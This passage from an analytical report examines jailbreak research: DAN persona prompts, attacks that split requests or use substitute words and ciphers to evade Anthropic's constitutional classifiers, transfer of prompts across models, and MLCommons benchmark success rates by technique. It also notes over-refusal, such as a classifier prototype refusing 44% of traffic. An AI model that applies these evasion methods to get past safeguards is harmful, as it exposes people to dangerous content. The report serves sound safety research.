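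The prototype was too strict for everyday use, since it refused about 44% of traffic on Anthropic's Claude website. Sharma and colleagues then built a cheaper version to block information about chemical weapons. It reduced the success rate of automated jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from its training from 86% to less than 5%. It also refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The bounty participants did not attack this later version, so the study did not show that one system was both practical for everyday use and resistant to thousands of hours of human effort.

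### Attacks on separate screening

Attackers later exploited the use of separate classifiers for prompts and answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that scattered pieces of a forbidden request through harmless text, making it hard for the input classifier to recognise. Other attacks had the model answer in substitute words, which a classifier that saw only the answer could mistake for harmless text.

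This is a much better example of a defence changing jailbreaks than anything in DAN's early history. The classifiers came first, the attacks exploited their separate views of the conversation, and the participants had been paid to break this system. But participants in the first bounty had already tried encoding text and dividing tasks into harmless parts, so the defence may have made these techniques more valuable without inspiring them. A paid contest is also weak evidence of what people on forums do.

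Disguising a prompt to get it past the classifiers can also make the model's answers less reliable. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of the questions in a difficult science test correctly, but only 49% under one such attack and 32.3% under another.

Anthropic responded with a classifier that reads the answer together with the input. This initially required more computation, so Cunningham and colleagues added a lightweight check that selects conversations for further screening. In the final system, this check is a linear probe, a simple calculation on numbers the chatbot has already produced while writing. It sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier.

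In the table, a "serious flaw" is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Serious flaws | Attempts | Relative computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
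| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Linear probe, then a larger classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The savings are clear, but the evidence for greater security is less certain. At the rate found for the separate classifiers, 198,000 attempts would have revealed 3.7 serious flaws on average, with about a 12% chance of revealing one or none. The tests also used different chatbots, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between some tests.

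Bounty participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. Experts outside the bounty found some for the version with two classifiers in sequence, using automated tools and considerable effort. The bounty results are therefore better evidence that universal jailbreaks had become harder to find than that none existed.

These classifiers also cover only the subjects in their constitution, which in the published tests were weapons capable of mass harm. The success of a persona prompt that asks for abuse or explicit fiction would still depend mainly on the chatbot's own safety training. Such prompts therefore still have many uses. *Blind Compliance* (2026), an analysis of one persona jailbreak, describes jailbreaks as freely available and widely distributed in the communities that make them.

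## Spread across models and model generations

A jailbreak can spread in three senses. Its text may work on a model that its author never tried, its idea may survive in new wording after the original text stops working, or people may keep using it whether or not it works. Suppose the student's usher prompt gets this year's chatbot to reveal the ending of *Hamlet*. If next year's chatbot answers the same prompt, the text has carried over. If it refuses that prompt but answers one about a talkative stagehand, only the idea has carried over. If students keep pasting in the usher prompt because a friend recommended it, the prompt is still in use, even if the chatbot refuses every time.

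Researchers can test whether a particular jailbreak prompt transfers by running it unchanged on several models. To test whether the underlying technique transfers, they need to sort attacks by technique and try new examples of each. Neither test shows what people actually type, so researchers have to observe that directly.

### The same prompts on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In the spring of 2023, Liu and colleagues tested the same 78 JailbreakChat prompts on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The four numbered DANs in the comparison are dated before OpenAI released GPT-4 in mid-March, so they cannot have been written for that model. The table gives success rates for six topics, with 1,950 attempts per topic on each model. It omits two other topics, on which every attempt succeeded.

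| Topic | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 87.7% | 76.5% |
| Privacy violations | 86.4% | 70.1% |
| Illegal activities | 86.3% | 69.6% |
| Adult content | 84.5% | 69.4% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 79.3% | 65.9% |
| Harassment, hatred and violence | 73.4% | 45.2% |
| **All six** | **82.9%** | **66.1%** |

GPT-4 resisted more often on every topic, but two-thirds of the attempts still succeeded. The prompts made the difference on some topics. When the researchers asked GPT-4 the questions about fraud and illegal activities without a jailbreak prompt, it answered none of them in 50 attempts.

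An error in the paper understates GPT-4's resistance to jailbreaks. The text gives GPT-4's average success rate as 87.2%, but that is the rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo over all eight topics. GPT-4's rate, calculated from its counts, is 74.6%. One table also gives the two models' combined successes as 25,241 out of 31,200, while another gives 27,326. GPT-4's greater resistance is therefore more certain than the size of the gap between the models.

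Wei and colleagues also found role-play prompts less effective on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5, but *Do Anything Now* found no average difference between the two. The three studies used different prompts, questions and definitions of success, but all found that many persona prompts still worked on GPT-4. The unannounced change to GPT-3.5 in November 2023 did far more to stop such prompts than the move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 had.

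### DAN and GCG on later models

Researchers who propose a new attack usually run older ones for comparison, which provides some evidence of how well the older attacks work on later models. In *FORGEDAN*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared their attack with a fixed DAN-style prompt and with GCG. They tested three open models from 2024 and a proprietary one they call TranSpec. The requests came from AdvBench, the set of 520 harmful requests published with GCG, and from the logs of an unnamed AI company.

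| Model | DAN, AdvBench | GCG, AdvBench | DAN, logged requests | GCG, logged requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.4% | 1.9% | 19.0% | 11.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 23.7% | 0.2% | 43.1% | 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.6% | 2.3% | 51.8% | 18.2% |
| TranSpec | 41.0% | 3.8% | 46.7% | 7.3% |

The DAN prompt outperformed GCG in every comparison. On Gemma 2, it also outperformed AutoDAN and PAIR on the AdvBench requests. Cheng and colleagues still describe human-written DAN prompts as much less effective than automated attacks. That is more accurate for their own attack, which succeeded in 55% to 98% of cases on AdvBench, than for the other automated attacks.

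These numbers may understate the older methods, because Cheng and colleagues were promoting a rival method and had little reason to get the best results from the others. GCG needs a model's gradients, but they describe the test as black-box and reached DeepSeek-V3 through an API. The low GCG rates therefore probably measure how well suffixes transfer, not how well GCG works when the attacker has the model's weights.

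On Gemma 2, GCG suffixes succeeded in 0.4% of cases with AdvBench requests they were not made for, and in 16.1% with the logged requests. The higher rates on the logged requests probably don't mean the attacks are better suited to real users' questions, because more than half of those requests (76 of 137) concerned profanity, which a model may produce without a jailbreak. The tables don't include results for the plain requests, so readers can't tell from them how much either attack added.

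A comparison of seven small open models, mostly from 2024, suggests that which model is attacked matters at least as much as when it was released. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, sent every model the same 250 prompts. The 50 persona prompts, which used DAN and similar characters, produced at least partly harmful answers in 62% of cases on Mistral 7B, but in only 6% on average on the other six models. Evidently, a developer's training can make a prompt nearly useless on one model even though it still works on another of the same size.

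Prompts that put the request in a hypothetical or fictional setting succeeded 53.4% of the time across all seven models, compared with 14.0% for persona prompts. If these figures are right, hypothetical and fictional framing has outlasted the persona prompt. But the judge was one of the seven models under test, and the researchers had not yet checked its ratings against human labels. It rated only 2.6% of all answers as fully harmful, and most of the successes had heavy caveats or missing details.

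### The MLCommons benchmark

The most systematic recent evidence about jailbreak ideas comes from MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight systems in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, whose results were released in October. They sent every system 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of eleven categories of harm, first unaltered and then rewritten with jailbreaks taken from research papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions. Each attack was a single message. The team built twelve attacks but excluded one because the automated judge could not assess it properly.

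The main measure is the resilience gap, the fall in the share of safe answers when the attacks are added:

*RG* = safe share without attack − safe share under attack

The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without attacks to 18.65% under attack, an increase of 7.57 percentage points.

Results varied widely around this average, depending on the technique. Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe answers in 35.7% of cases, and "wrappers and schemas", which put the request inside a structured format, did so in 32.8%. Encodings, direct orders to override the rules and small alterations to the text all had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%, hardly above the rate with no attack. Role-play still worked on these systems, but the direct override, one of the oldest jailbreak ideas, had almost stopped working.

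This is evidence about role-play in general, not about any particular prompt. Maple and colleagues withhold the names and wording of their attacks, partly so that developers cannot train their models on them. The role-play attack could be a version of DAN, a prompt that borrowed from it or an unrelated one. The low rates for encodings are also ambiguous, because a system that cannot decode a request will give a harmless answer whether or not its safety training covers that encoding.

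### Results by type of harm and by system

The attacks had the largest effect on requests that systems usually refused when asked directly.

| Type of harm | Gap (points) | Unsafe without attack | Unsafe under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 15.11 | 1.56% | 16.67% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 14.20 | 3.65% | 17.85% |
| Non-violent crimes | 11.59 | 8.85% | 20.45% |
| Intellectual property | 8.60 | 14.06% | 22.66% |
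| Hate | 4.08 | 17.71% | 21.79% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 1.99 | 14.06% | 16.05% |
| Sexual content | −2.64 | 20.31% | 17.67% |

Maple and colleagues point out that a jailbreak has more refusals to remove when models usually refuse the request. The figures without attacks also rest on few answers. With 24 requests and eight systems, each category has 192 answers, so the 1.56% for violent crimes represents three unsafe answers. If the judge had wrongly flagged three more, the rate would have doubled.

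The results differed sharply by system size. The three smaller systems had an average gap of about 21 points. Of the five larger ones, three gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it, and a fourth had a gap of only 3.3 points. The overall average gap of 7.57 points therefore describes neither group. If all eight systems count equally, the larger five must average slightly below zero. With so few systems, the difference between the groups may reflect which developers made them rather than their size.

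Three things could explain why a system becomes safer under attack. It may fail to understand the rewritten request. It may recognise the form of a jailbreak and refuse whatever the prompt contains, as GPT-3.5 did in November 2023 when it declined to do simple sums. Or the judge may miss harmful content in an oddly formatted answer. The benchmark does not distinguish between these. Only the second would count as a defence, though it also blocks harmless requests.

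An earlier version of the benchmark reported a gap of 19.8 points for text systems, compared with 7.57 in the new version. The two versions used different systems, requests, attacks and judges, so the drop is not evidence that models improved. The three smaller systems in the new version come close to the old figure.

### How far to trust the MLCommons judge

The team checked its judge on 859 answers that people had labelled. The judge passed 16.4% of the unsafe answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. If *t* is the true share of unsafe answers and the same error rates apply, the measured share should be

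*m* = 0.836*t* + 0.379(1 − *t*) = 0.379 + 0.457*t*

Even a perfectly safe system would then appear unsafe 37.9% of the time. But the measured rate under attack was only 18.65%, so these error rates cannot both hold for the whole benchmark. The labelled answers were probably harder to judge than the average answer, since a plain refusal is easy to recognise. The judge was therefore probably more accurate on the benchmark than in the check, but nobody knows by how much.

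The judge's errors may also vary with the type of attack. Role-play tends to produce stories, and a judge might flag a sinister but useless story as harmful. Such false alarms would raise the rate for role-play and make the rates for different types of harm more similar under attack. The rates do converge, ranging from 1.56% to 20.31% without attacks and from 14.78% to 22.66% with them. Successful jailbreaks could produce the same pattern, however, so the convergence doesn't show whether false alarms raised the rates.

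The human labels have limits of their own. Nine reviewers labelled the first 40 answers and largely agreed on whether each was unsafe (0.88 on the team's measure of reliability), but one person labelled the rest. The requests were not a random sample either. The team kept only those that had drawn an unsafe answer from at least two of twelve systems in an earlier test, and favoured those that most systems had handled safely. It also set up each attack in whichever way had worked best on three other models. (One of these three was also among the eight systems in the final test, an overlap that the team discovered afterwards and disclosed.)

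We can be more confident in the ranking of techniques than in the percentages, because the difference between 35.7% and 15% is large. But the ranking covers only eleven attacks on eight open systems, and no closed models. The benchmark also has no multi-turn attacks, so it doesn't show whether Crescendo still works.

### What attackers chose to use

*Guarding the Guardrails* offers a small sample of the jailbreaks people choose, something success rates do not show. In 2025, 48 master's students at Sapienza University in Rome had two hours each to attack a small Italian language model. They produced 1,364 conversations, of which 185 succeeded. The researchers labelled each conversation with every technique it contained, so the categories overlap.

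| Technique | Conversations | Share of all | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fiction | 696 | 51.0% | 15.1% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 10.2% | 9.4% |
| Privilege escalation | 100 | 7.3% | 11.0% |
| Ready-made optimised strings | 51 | 3.7% | 23.5% |
| DAN prompts | 22 | 1.6% | 31.8% |
| No technique | 110 | 8.1% | 6.4% |

The students rarely used DAN itself, but its basic idea was more common. They combined role-play with other techniques 331 times, and in 240 of these they asked the model to be a different AI, such as a superior or opposite version of itself. Walker asked roughly the same of ChatGPT in December 2022. Some students may have borrowed the idea from DAN and others may have thought of it themselves, but the labels record only the technique, not where it came from.

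Role-play's popularity had little to do with its success, since optimised strings worked more often and students used them far less. However, the rules and short sessions discouraged optimisation. Students could try published strings but could not run their own search. DAN's 31.8% success rate represents seven successes in 22 conversations, which is compatible with a true rate from about 16% to 53%. Several tasks also concerned restrictions in the system message, such as a secret word, rather than refusals learned in safety training.

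Skilled attackers facing stronger defences seem to prefer ciphers. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) assembled 28 jailbreaks to test on Anthropic's models. These came from Anthropic's bug bounty, from specialists at the British and American governments' AI institutes, and from academic papers. Experienced attackers had developed most of them while trying to break deployed safeguards. Nineteen used ciphers to disguise the request and the answer, and the other nine used methods such as role-play, prompt injection and optimised suffixes.

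Ciphers made up 68% of this collection, whereas encoding and obfuscation of any kind appeared in only 10% of the students' conversations. The difference makes sense because a cipher can hide forbidden content from a classifier that reads the conversation, but is of little use against a small model that can't decode it and has no classifier in front of it. Zhu and colleagues chose their jailbreaks to cover a range of realistic techniques, so the proportions don't measure how often attackers use each one. The collection does show that all the main single-message families were still part of the repertoire in 2026.

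People still remember the name DAN, but that doesn't prove anyone still pastes in the prompt. Kumari's newspaper explainer in *Explained*, from November 2026, gives DAN as one of its two named examples of a jailbreak, almost four years after Walker's post.

### A common scale for severity

Kumari reported on a framework for rating jailbreaks from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Version 1.0 covers attempts to get past a model's cybersecurity safeguards. The framework scores a successful jailbreak by the restricted capability it unlocks, how broad or powerful that capability is, how easy the jailbreak is to use, and how easily others can find and reproduce it.

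The last two scores are relevant to spread. A DAN prompt from a public forum would score high on both, because anyone could find it and paste it in, but it might unlock only bad language. A cipher that took an expert weeks to develop might be hard to find and use, yet unlock a far more dangerous capability. Counting how many people share each prompt would make DAN look like the more serious problem.

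The framework, as Kumari describes it, rates how easily a jailbreak could spread, not how far it has spread. It has no separate score for how many models a jailbreak works on. The Forum has asked for comments by 21 December 2026, so the scores may change.

### Gaps in the record

Much of the evidence is private. Some Discord users kept their prompts to themselves in 2023, and MLCommons now withholds its attacks. Outsiders therefore can't check these prompts for copied wording, which would be the strongest evidence of descent. MLCommons does let approved auditors examine its records, so an auditor could in principle compare the MLCommons role-play attack with the DAN series.

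A developer can change a closed model without changing its name, and outsiders may notice only if they happen to repeat a test. A report that a jailbreak "stopped working on GPT-3.5" is therefore incomplete without a date. Downloaded weights stay the same. MLCommons tested only open-weight systems because it could control what happened to its prompts and because the terms of service for closed systems may forbid such attacks. It still lost two of the ten systems it had selected when the company hosting them changed its service.

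Differences between judges can create a trend where none exists. Niloy and Rahaman's language-model judge found almost no difference between Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, with success rates of 17.2% and 18.4%. The program they had used first, which counted an answer as a success if it contained no phrase from a list of refusals, gave rates of 16.8% and 40.8%. The list contained only straight apostrophes, and Llama 3.1 often wrote its refusals with curly ones. At least 49 of its 102 apparent successes were such refusals, and removing them reduces the rate to 21.2%. Niloy and Rahaman withdrew any claim that Meta had weakened its safety training between versions.

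Maple and colleagues could not reproduce some of the success rates published for the attacks they used. They attribute this to differing definitions of success, newer models and attacks tuned to a single target. The published rates may still be correct. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to rebuild 30 attacks from their papers, matching the original models, requests and judges as closely as they could. On average, their success rates were only 0.26 percentage points above the published ones.

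The individual errors behind that average ranged from 16 points too low to 20 points too high, and were typically 5.7 points. The average also benefits from a one-sided correction, because Fang and colleagues had an agent look for the fault and try again when a rebuilt attack fell more than ten points short, but not when one overshot. Even so, the results suggest that many published rates hold under the original conditions but may not carry over to other models and judges.

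Few studies test the same jailbreak text on successive models with the same requests and judge. The December 2022 version of ChatGPT is no longer available, so nobody can now measure how well the earliest jailbreaks, such as Walker's first prompt, worked on it. Anyone can still try that prompt on a new model, but a refusal would be hard to interpret without further tests, such as rewording the prompt or attaching it to a harmless question, as *Do Anything Now* did with GPT-3.5. The MLCommons benchmark attached its attacks only to harmful requests, so its results don't show whether the three systems that became safer under attack had detected the harmful request or only the jailbreak.
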